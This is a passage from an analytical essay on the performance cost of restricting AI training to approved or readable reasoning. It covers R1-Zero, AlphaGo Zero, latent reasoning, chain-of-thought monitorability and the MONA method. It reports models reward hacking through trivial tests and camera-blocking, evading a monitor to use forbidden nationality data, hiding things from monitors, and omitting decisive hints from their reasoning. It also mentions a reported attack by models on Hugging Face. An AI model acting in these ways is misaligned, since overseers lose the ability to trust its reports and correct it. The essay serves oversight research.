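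Dev2 is a fairer comparison because it had also trained with outcome rewards. It trailed R1-Zero by 3.9 points on AIME, 5.1 on GPQA Diamond and 14.2 on CNMO. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so that gap is about one question. The CNMO gap is harder to dismiss, and even the final R1 stayed 9.3 points behind on that test. R1-Zero and Dev2 scored the same on MATH-500, probably because both got nearly everything right. In programming, Dev1 beat R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench but trailed it on two other tests. Dev2 and the later versions beat R1-Zero on all four of DeepSeek's programming tests.

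The comparison is still far from a controlled experiment. DeepSeek used about 101,000 hours of GPU time (time on AI chips) to train R1-Zero and about 41,000 to train R1, plus 5,000 to create R1's training examples. Because R1 depended on R1-Zero, as explained below, producing it took 147,000 hours in total, about 45% more than R1-Zero alone. The later stages also added a lot of new data, which surely accounts for some of R1's gains.

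The readable examples began as R1-Zero's own solutions. DeepSeek kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and human annotators rewrote some in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. R1 therefore learned a human style of writing along with methods that R1-Zero had found through outcome rewards. An overseer who forbade outcome-only training from the start could not have made these examples.

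The annotators' style also has a drawback for oversight. Guo and colleagues chose it mainly because users prefer it, and they acknowledge that first-person reasoning may make users trust it more than they should. They suspect that R1-Zero's raw reasoning has potential beyond what people currently know how to do, and rewriting it in a human style might lose some of that potential.

A smaller experiment in the supplement comes closer to the ideal design. DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion parameters twice, once with a reward for keeping its reasoning in one language and once without. The reward was the fraction of words in the target language. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the mixing stayed low, the mathematics score was about the same, and the programming score fell slightly. This is good evidence that one mild restriction does little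 harm to one small model's performance. It doesn't show how the loss in performance changes with model size, and a model can keep to English while reasoning in ways an overseer would reject.

DeepSeek's results suggest that how much performance an overseer gives up depends heavily on which technique they forbid. Outcome rewards raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, a gain of 62 points, although imitating human solutions might have achieved part of that. Requiring readable text lowered Dev2's score on the same test by about 4 points. An overseer who allows outcome rewards but requires legible reasoning would probably give up much less performance than one who forbids outcome rewards.

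### The lesson of Go

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) is an early comparison of learning from people with learning from results. Its program, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules of Go and random moves, and improved by playing itself. The researchers also trained a network with the same structure on the games of strong human players. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was the better player within 24 hours.

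After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts how often one player will beat another. AlphaGo Master, which used much the same algorithm but started from human games and some hand-designed features, reached 4,858 and lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11.

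AlphaGo Zero also shows how much search can be worth. Its network had an Elo rating of only 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead, and search added more than 2,100 points. AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, was 327 points. An overseer who let the program learn from its own games but forbade any search too large to read would have given up far more strength than one who required it to start from human games. The comparisons between self-play and human data were not perfectly fair, since self-play used much more computing than imitation did, and AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master differed in more than their starting data.

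Silver and Sutton treat these programs as a sign of what AI could do elsewhere, noting that AlphaZero found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. They concede that such programs never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to the open-ended problems of the real world, but they expect the next generation of agents to do so. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised around a billion dollars in its first round. Approved systems may therefore face a well-funded rival built on this idea.

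Silver and Sutton expect human judgement to put a ceiling on an AI's performance when people judge its actions before seeing the results. Both are happy for an AI to learn from people's reports of results, such as someone saying that a cake they ate tasted good. If Silver and Sutton are right about the ceiling, the restricted system in a fair comparison would level off while the unrestricted one kept improving. DeepSeek's results can't test this prediction, because R1-Zero and R1 came in only one size and both learned from outcome rewards.

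### Evidence that human-like reasoning costs little

Outcome rewards may work largely by strengthening habits that people already approve of. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. With identical training, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Qwen already tended to check its work, backtrack from dead ends, set subgoals and work backward from the target, while Llama rarely did.

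The researchers then showed Llama examples of these four habits before training it again, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as examples with right ones, as long as they displayed the habits. An overseer would have no reason to object to any of the four, so in this case approved reasoning helped. But both models still needed outcome rewards to improve, and Countdown is a simple game where a program can check every answer.

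Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a related question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with outcome rewards did better than the base models on a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given enough attempts, sometimes hundreds.

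Training can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 6%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will never solve B.

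If this is generally true, outcome rewards mostly pick out reasoning that a model has already learned from human text, and an overseer might be able to approve much of it. DeepSeek's account fits this view. Guo and colleagues write that their base model had already seen a lot of step-by-step reasoning, some of it in answers by OpenAI's models that had spread across the web. They say this exposure helped the model generate plausible solutions for training to select from. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) similarly describes the company's early work on reasoning models as "unlocking" an ability of pretrained models.

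The base model still isn't competitive, because a system that needs 256 attempts uses far more computing for each answer than one that needs a single attempt, and it also needs a way to recognise the right answer. Other researchers dispute the finding itself. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and the trained model solved some problems that its base model never solved, however many times it tried. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that reasoning models were starting to push the boundaries of science, so experiments on small models in 2025 may be a poor guide to what outcome rewards can now add.

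In the board game Diplomacy, staying close to human play can make a program stronger. Seven players form and break alliances, so a move's value depends on how other people will respond. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, designed a search that maximises

expected value − λ × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the program's choices from those of a network trained on human games. The best policy chooses each move with a probability proportional to h × e^(v/λ), where h is the probability that a human would choose the move and v is its expected value. The number λ sets how strict the restriction is. Suppose people choose one move 99% of the time and another 1% of the time. The program will choose the two equally often only if the rare move is worth about 4.6λ more. It will never choose a move to which the human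 network gives zero probability, for the same reason that Christiano's block-stacking robot never stacked the blocks slowly.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built on this method in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They entered two programs in a 200-game tournament of Diplomacy without conversation, with 62 human players. Both programs averaged a higher score than every person who played more than two games. An earlier program that learned without human data had been superhuman in a two-player version, but it did badly among human-like players in the full game because it had learned conventions those players did not share.

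Requiring an AI to reason in ways people approve of can therefore improve its performance when success depends on working with people. That may apply to negotiation or management, but it gives little reason to expect the same in mathematics or engineering, where a result works whether or not other people would have thought of it. The Diplomacy programs also searched extensively, so forbidding search would have made them much weaker.

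### Reasoning in vectors

An ordinary language model processes the text so far through many layers and ends with a vector. It uses this vector to choose the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then feeds the token back in at the first layer. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026), the definition of vector reasoning replaces the token with the vector itself. If F is the network, x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far and hₜ is the latest vector, then the next vector is

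hₜ₊₁ = F(x₁, …, xₜ, hₜ).

The model repeats this as many times as it needs and returns to text only to write its answer.

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information. A vector of 5,000 16-bit numbers can hold 80,000 bits, although a network could probably use only a small part of that. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes written reasoning as a bottleneck because it must form coherent language and pass through one token at a time. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of vector reasoning, describes a method called Coconut in which a single vector can represent several lines of reasoning, so the model can explore them in parallel before committing to any.

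Reasoning in vectors is not better at everything. *Beyond the Black Box* reports a proof that high certainty lets a model that reasons in vectors carry out precise steps but makes it less likely to explore alternatives.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) explains that developers do not directly supervise the intermediate vectors during training, so no human example or rating determines what each should contain. Researchers can compare the vectors with written reasoning, or alter the vectors and see whether the answer changes as expected. These methods help researchers understand a finished model, but they are much harder than reading a sentence and deciding whether to approve it.

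An overseer cannot forbid all reasoning in vectors, since every language model computes with vectors between one token and the next, so the overseer has to decide how much to allow. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends measuring "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest chain of computation that a model can complete without writing anything down. If a model has 60 layers, running through them twice for each token gives a depth of about 120 layers, while feeding a vector back through them 100 times gives about 6,000.

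Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, also proposes that developers measure how much a new design improves a model's performance without written reasoning, and compare that with the improvement in its overall performance. If past models typically gained one point without written reasoning for every two points overall, a design that gained two for every two would be a warning sign. Developers could use the same figures to estimate what they would lose by forbidding the design.

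The question became urgent in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report in *The Information* that Astra uses "recurrent depth", meaning it passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. This lets a smaller, cheaper model do more thinking per token. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

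Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. GPT-4 could do little in one step, so Hashim concludes that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Hashim also points out that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disputes the report. The company acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but says it did not intend this.

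If the report is right, Astra is a modest step toward vector reasoning and still far from a model that thinks entirely in vectors. A factor of two is small next to the hundredfold increase in the example above. But outsiders have to trust OpenAI on this. A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research called on companies to let third parties verify such figures for both released models and internal prototypes. Interviews with employees might be enough, in which case companies would not have to reveal their designs.

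### How readable written reasoning still is

Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has read an unusual amount of frontier models' raw reasoning. *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"; Techno 之王, 2026) summarises his findings. During training, words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became far more common than in ordinary English. Schoen estimates that about a third of these uses have something close to the word's usual meaning, and that the rest are too vague to interpret. One model wrote "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a mathematics problem, then continued working on the problem without comment.

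Schoen's explanation is that nothing in training pushes a model's private reasoning toward standard English. DeepSeek's small experiment supports this, because its model switched between languages until a reward stopped it. But a reward for using English words wouldn't catch an English word used in an unusual sense, such as "marinade". An overseer who also wanted ordinary meanings would need a stricter test, and DeepSeek's result doesn't show how much that would reduce performance.

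Even so, strange reasoning can be informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that most frontier reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In almost every setting OpenAI studied, reading a model's chain of thought caught much more than watching only its actions and final answers. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper on this research, adds that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor.

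OpenAI also found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger model that thinks briefly, and is easier to monitor. However, it uses more computing each time someone runs it. This makes the cost of using an approved method easy for a developer to measure, since performance stays the same and the extra computing shows up on a bill. The approach works only when a smaller model can catch up by thinking longer, which may not be possible on the hardest tasks.

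Later evidence from OpenAI is less encouraging. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured what models could do without written reasoning and how well they could control what appeared in their chain of thought. Base models that predicted text better could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes increased this ability further. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

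draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence for the same link between better prediction and unwritten reasoning. The author wants every leading developer to publish its own figures.

If the link holds, requiring readable text will protect less and less, even if it still barely lowers performance. A future model could write an acceptable chain of thought while doing much of the important work between tokens. To keep all of that work visible, the overseer would have to limit the base model's capability, which would lower performance by far more than the few points DeepSeek gave up on AIME. *Chain of Thought Monitorability (2025)*, a position paper whose endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, warned that this kind of oversight might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect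 it.

Developers may be able to recover some readability with more training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its final output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The stage needs no human labels and no monitor, so the model isn't trained against the system meant to catch it. To measure any loss of performance at the frontier, a developer could train two copies of a leading model, only one of them with the extra stage, and compare them on difficult work.

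## Choosing whether the overseer approves examples, steps or results

Outcome rewards bring large gains but can teach a model to cheat, so a developer has to decide how much of the training signal should come from results and how much from examples or approval of individual steps.

### What each signal can teach

Suppose a developer wants an AI to run the heating in a large office building. If the AI learns from examples, it copies the decisions of experienced engineers. It can pick up skills the engineers couldn't put into words, such as recognizing from a combination of readings that a pump is about to fail. But it also copies their mistakes, and nothing in its training pushes it to do better than they did.

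If an engineer rates each adjustment the AI proposes, the AI can learn to make any adjustment the engineer recognises as sensible, including ones the engineer would never have thought of. But it goes wrong when a bad adjustment looks good to the engineer, and it misses good adjustments that look bad.

If the developer rewards warm rooms and low bills, the AI can learn any method that achieves them, even if no engineer understands why it works. It can also learn to heat the thermometers instead of the rooms.

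Judging an idea is usually easier than thinking of it, so a system that learns from an overseer's approval of each step can outdo the overseer. It is less clear whether such a system can keep up with one that learns from results.

### Early experiments in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two signals on school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained faulty reasoning. People rated the steps by marking the first significant error in each solution. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a significant error as a step that is incorrect, or that makes the right answer unreachable unless the model revises that step.

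Training on answers alone gave about as few wrong answers as training on steps, and needed fewer labels. Sound reasoning required step ratings or a good approximation to them. In the best results, 12.7% of answers were wrong, compared with the previous record of 16.8%. Among solutions with right answers, the share with faulty reasoning, which checking the answer can't detect, fell from 14% to 3.4%.

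*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) found that step ratings also improved answers on harder problems. The researchers trained one reward model on about 800,000 human ratings of individual steps and another on final answers only. A language model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and each reward model picked the solution it scored highest. The step-trained model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and the answer-trained model for 72.4%. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%.

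Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax" because the safer method also performed better. However, their reward models only chose between finished solutions. The language model never trained on the ratings, so it could not learn which bad steps the reward model scores too highly. A system trained by step approval could learn this with each update.

### Where step ratings have struggled

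Work from the past two years supports rating steps in mathematics but gives less reason to expect a benefit elsewhere. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that models that rate steps improve reasoning more than models that rate results, especially in mathematics, though they are harder to build. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic settles whether a step is correct. Even in mathematics, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that step-rating models typically fail on problems harder than those in the standard collections, and that they did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. These failures matter because a developer who wants a model to surpass people needs good ratings on problems that nobody has labelled yet.

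Instructions to raters can build in a bias against difficult work. *VersaPRM* (2025) extends step ratings beyond mathematics. Its raters are told to mark a step as good only if it is easy to verify, and as bad if checking it would take extensive effort, such as a detailed calculation or an obscure reference. This is a reasonable way to avoid approving mistakes, but it also marks down correct steps because they are hard to check, which is what Dai was worried about.

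A comparison with a model solution can be stricter still. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment on school mathematics in which the step reward is the proportion of steps that match a worked solution. The researchers combined it with an outcome reward:

reward = λ × step reward + (1 − λ) × outcome reward.

They tried 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for λ. Suppose one solution reaches the right answer but shares no steps with the worked solution, and another matches 80% of the steps but gets the answer wrong. With λ at 0.9, the correct solution earns 0.1 and the wrong one earns 0.72. With λ at 0.1, they earn 0.9 and 0.08. A developer can therefore use λ to choose how heavily to penalise originality, but changing it also changes how much results count.

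Models can also learn to game step ratings. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a learned rater can exploit the rater's quirks to score higher without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that developers had escaped much of this problem by checking answers with a program, and that learned step raters reintroduce it. It proposes checking steps with programs too, for example by testing whether each operation produces the right kind of data. This removes the human judge but only works for properties a program can check.

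When an agent acts in the world, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers estimate the action's value from what happens later. One method has the model finish the task many times from that step and scores the step by the fraction of attempts that succeed. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. This method scores individual steps, but the scores come from results rather than an overseer's approval, so an action that sets up a successful cheat would score well.

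### Training on one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, describes a Google DeepMind method that keeps later results out of the training signal. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, which takes several steps, none of which would be enough on its own.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system in state sᵢ learns to choose the action a that maximises

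r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …].

Here r is the reward for one step, E is the expected value, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Because later rewards count, the system learns to give up some reward now to earn more afterwards. It can learn long plans this way, but it can also learn to tamper with the tests it will face.

Rating every step does not remove this incentive if training still maximises the total. A system can accept a poor rating on one step because it makes the next ten easier. MONA instead trains the system to maximise

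rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps the rest of the task. The training looks only one step ahead, while the overseer looks as far ahead as they can. The system can still carry out a long plan, provided the overseer sees the point of each step.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the incentives this creates. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. A system has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that its training maximises. Under ordinary training, an action affects the current state and, through it, every later one. Each state leads to a reward that training maximises, so the system has an incentive to control them all. Under MONA, training maximises only the immediate reward and the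 approval. The action still affects later states, but those states affect neither, so the system has no incentive to control them.

Even when the theorem holds, the system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates, so a model that had picked up long-term goals in some other way could still pursue them.

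The paper also proves that a system that maximises the MONA objective scores at least as well as the overseer from any starting point, provided the approval correctly predicts how well the overseer would do if they took over after each action. At each step, the system picks the action that would leave the overseer best placed. A perfect copy of the overseer would only match the overseer's score. But the theorem sets only a minimum and doesn't establish how far above the overseer the system will score.

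### Better code from a lower score

The researchers first tested MONA on a programming task with two steps. A model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a problem description and wrote ten tests for a solution. Then it wrote a program and earned a reward based on the proportion of its own tests that the program passed. Another language model had rated the tests for correctness, but it had no instructions to check whether they covered the whole problem. A developer would face a similar situation if an AI helped set the standard for its own work.

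With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by programs that passed them without solving the problem. For a task that involved counting items in a list, it might test only an empty list and then write a program that always returned zero. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, as measured by thorough tests the researchers kept separate. Both methods used the same ratings and rewards, and the pattern held across ten training runs for each.

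The scoring rules explain the difference. The rating of the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose, for illustration, that the rater gives easy tests 0.9 and thorough tests 1, and the program later passes all of the easy tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. In ordinary training, easy tests score a total of 1.09 and thorough tests 0.80, so training favours easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the weighted rating alone, which is 0.09 for easy tests and 0.10 for thorough ones, so it favours thorough tests.

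The example depends on the rater slightly preferring thorough tests. If easy and thorough tests earned the same rating, MONA would give the AI no reason to prefer either. When Filan (2025) raised this in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of the researchers, thought the rater probably did have a mild preference for thorough tests, as a person would, but the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA removes a reason to cheat, but the overseer still has to prefer good work at least slightly.

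MONA also did not stop cheating within a single step. Sometimes the model wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test, which the researchers discouraged with a penalty for long programs. They argue that cheating in one step is easier to catch because it leaves less room to mislead the overseer.

The task was also somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance. The experiment is good evidence that work can be better even when its measured score is lower, but it doesn't show that MONA would produce a better programmer than the methods developers use on their best models.

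### How far ahead to look

The researchers used a simple grid game to vary how far ahead an agent was trained to optimize. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera sees the box and ends the game. It earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. If it first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

The researchers trained a well-behaved agent that pushed in only one box, and based their approval of each move on how many points that agent would be expected to earn afterwards. Blocking the camera brought no extra approval, since the well-behaved agent would never have used the opportunity to score twice.

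An agent trained to look one move ahead did what the researchers wanted. As they extended the horizon towards the full 50 moves, it began to block the camera, starting in positions where cheating would be rewarded soonest. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent often failed at the task with a one-move horizon. A longer horizon compensated for the errors, and the agent could still succeed without cheating at horizons that Lindner put at roughly five to fifteen moves. This range narrowed as the approval became less accurate.

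Lindner was surprised by how little the errors mattered. But random errors are a mild test, because they are no more likely to favour cheating than any other behaviour. An overseer who consistently overrates a certain kind of bad plan would be more dangerous, and the experiment did not include one.

Looking further ahead usually improves performance, but not always. In an example from the paper, one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends up with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares totals of −9 and 9, takes the second path, and ends up with −91. A developer therefore can't assume that each extra step will bring the system closer to its rival's performance.

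The developer also has to decide what counts as a step. Lindner suggested making each step the longest period in which the model could not do catastrophic harm or start a plan that people could not undo. For example, an overseer might stop an agent after an hour and rate its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and rewarding the result. Collecting these ratings is expensive, but some of the experiments needed less trial and error because approval helped the agent find good early steps.

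### The price of ignoring a fact

The loan experiment most clearly measures what an overseer can lose. The researchers invented loan applications in which income and expenses predicted the correct decision 70% of the time. Nationality predicted the decision 100% of the time, but the overseer had forbidden the model to use it. The model first summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model then made its decision from the summary alone.

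Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025) report in *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback* that the model trained with MONA reached about 70%, roughly the best possible score without using applicants' nationality, which was forbidden. The model given ordinary training scored almost perfectly because it had found a way to use nationality despite the monitor. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality on each application and seeing the decisions change.

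The approved system therefore lost 30 percentage points, and more computing could not recover them because the permitted facts contain nothing more to learn. A lender would presumably accept this loss, because the rule exists to keep nationality out of its decisions. Dai's question is harder when the forbidden information is something people would gladly use if they understood it, such as an unfamiliar pattern in medical scans. If an overseer rules it out, the approved system could face the same kind of limit on its performance, which a rival free to use the information would not face.

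### Keeping results out of the approval

In the loan task, the researchers tried to improve the overseer's approval by checking what each summary led to. They gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as the approval. Nationality began to influence the decisions again, even though the training still optimized only one step ahead, because a summary that led the copy to use nationality produced better decisions and so earned more approval.

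MONA's benefit depends on rewarding steps for making sense to the overseer. If approval is based on real results, the approval term brings back the later rewards that MONA removed. The table lists six ways to produce approval from Farquhar and colleagues, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides whether to approve | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task themselves | Rejects plans they couldn't carry out |
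| Predicts how useful the step will be if the AI continues | Misses good steps whose value they can't see |
| Relies on a prediction market or a research team | Forecasters may expect a high score without revealing that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task and looks at the result | The AI may steer them into completing a cheat |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulation | Rewards any cheat that works in the simulation |
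| Lets the AI finish the task in reality | Recreates ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers expect that the second method will often be the right one, because it lets the system follow plans that the overseer can judge but could not carry out. Methods further down the table let the system learn more, but the overseer understands less of what it learns.

An overseer who only imagines a plan's result can still give it too much weight when deciding whether to approve. Filan gave the example of a plan to set up a company. An overseer who doesn't expect the company to do well has no special reason to approve, and one who sees that its profits would come from wrongdoing will refuse. But an overseer who correctly predicts the profits without seeing where they come from might approve. Lindner thought this case was less likely than either of the others, though he agreed that a prediction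 market could fail in this way. Better forecasting can therefore make an overseer less safe, unless the overseer also understands how the results would come about.

### Move 37

In March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA. An overseer rating the move in advance would have seen little point in it, so training would have made it less likely.

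Learning such moves from results is safe in Go because the rules define exactly what winning means. Elsewhere, a strategy nobody understands may earn a high score because it is a real discovery or because it exploits a mistake in the scoring. MONA is designed to avoid such exploits, even though this means missing the real discoveries.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that Move 37 was the best example. Lee Sedol thought about the move for a long time, and the commentators soon began to see the idea. Some opening moves that programs discovered would be harder to approve, because they look wrong until someone plays them forward, perhaps for ten moves. An overseer who could look that far ahead might approve them too.

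To settle the question, Filan proposed training a Go program with MONA, using a good amateur's judgement as the approval, and measuring how much stronger than the amateur it became. Lindner liked the idea. He expected the program to miss some exceptional moves but thought it might still play far better than people, because people recognise good moves more easily than they find them. Similarly, he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent but would not have thought of it himself. The experiment would be useful because it would produce a rating that a developer could compare directly with that of a program that learned from winning and losing.

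### Why the researchers would not use it yet

In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems with MONA unless even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They reasoned that these systems could do only limited harm and that developers could probably detect and correct reward hacking, so there was little reason to accept the lower measured scores MONA would usually give. They thought MONA might become necessary once developers could no longer rely on noticing reward hacking.

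The advice is nearly two years old, and the assumption that the harm is limited looks weaker after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The attack suggests that developers should test MONA on realistic agents before they need it, though it doesn't show that MONA would have prevented the attack.

One question in the discussion under the researchers' post was why companies were not already using the method if it makes capable agents. Shah, the paper's senior author, declined to speculate about companies' reasons but did not think they had already found every useful method. The team had tried more realistic tasks at the start of the project, but found it hard to make any multi-step reinforcement learning work on language models then. Lindner expected this to be much easier by 2025.

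### When the approval comes from a model

In the grid game, the approval came from an agent that already knew how to behave. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that agent with a learned overseer, which is closer to what a real developer would have. Two simple models estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour and the probability that it belonged to the cheat, and the approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

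In the original researchers' released data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training with ideal approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games.

Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of the results come from single runs. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or a cheating one. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat. The result is weak evidence about how much learned approval reduces performance, but it is a good reason to check how much work a system gets done before counting a low rate of cheating as a success.

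### Byrnes's doubts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined the same idea in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (Byrnes, 2023), before it was called MONA. He agreed that it solves a real but narrow problem. An overseer who rewards results can reinforce small grabs for power without noticing, and the system can learn to make larger ones. Rating proposals before anyone carries them out avoids this. But Byrnes expected the method to reduce capability greatly, possibly so much that a powerful AI trained this way could do nothing significant.

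One reason is that an overseer lacks the context the AI has built up during a project. Byrnes imagined an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The question might be excellent, but the overseer would have to recognise it as better than thousands of similar questions, which could require repeating much of the AI's work. The AI can't be relied on to choose the best question itself, because its training rewards the one that looks best to the overseer.

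Another reason is that useful work often involves finding out what one doesn't know. Suppose the AI says it is unsure about a rule on laser safety and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The overseer can't tell whether the AI is really unsure, so training favours purchases that look informative to the overseer, which may not be the ones the AI needs. Byrnes also expected the system to miss actions like AlphaGo's Move 37, whose reasons people can't follow.

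Byrnes noted that his argument assumes future AI will learn mainly through reinforcement, somewhat as a brain does, and may not apply to language models. The loan experiment partly supports this caveat. The training did not reward the model for putting useful facts in its summaries, but the model included them anyway, probably because it could already write good summaries. However, the applications were short, with only about five to ten relevant facts, so the task was much simpler than designing an aeroplane.

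Shah gave another partial answer, using the example of an agent that books a restaurant. If the overseer approves a click on the wrong link, they can approve going back at the next step, so the agent wastes time but still makes the booking. This works when mistakes soon become obvious. Byrnes's examples are harder because the overseer may never discover that a better question was available.

### Whether the visible steps produce the answer

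Byrnes also questioned whether step approval really applies to the reasoning process. An AI may think for hours and then print a proposal for the overseer to rate. The proposal is one step in a visible plan, but it is also the result of thinking that nobody saw. A chain of thought shows some of that thinking, but it lets the overseer judge how the system reasons only if the written steps are the ones that produce the answer.

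Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by changing the steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of the text. They found that reliance varied greatly between tasks, and that on most tasks larger models relied less on what they wrote.

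Another test changes the question, as the loan experiment did. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, an overseer reading the chain of thought would have approved reasoning that left out what had decided the answer.

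Training on outcomes made the chains of thought more complete at first, but the improvement levelled off while the models still failed to mention most hints. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a hint let them earn reward for wrong answers. The models learned to use the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

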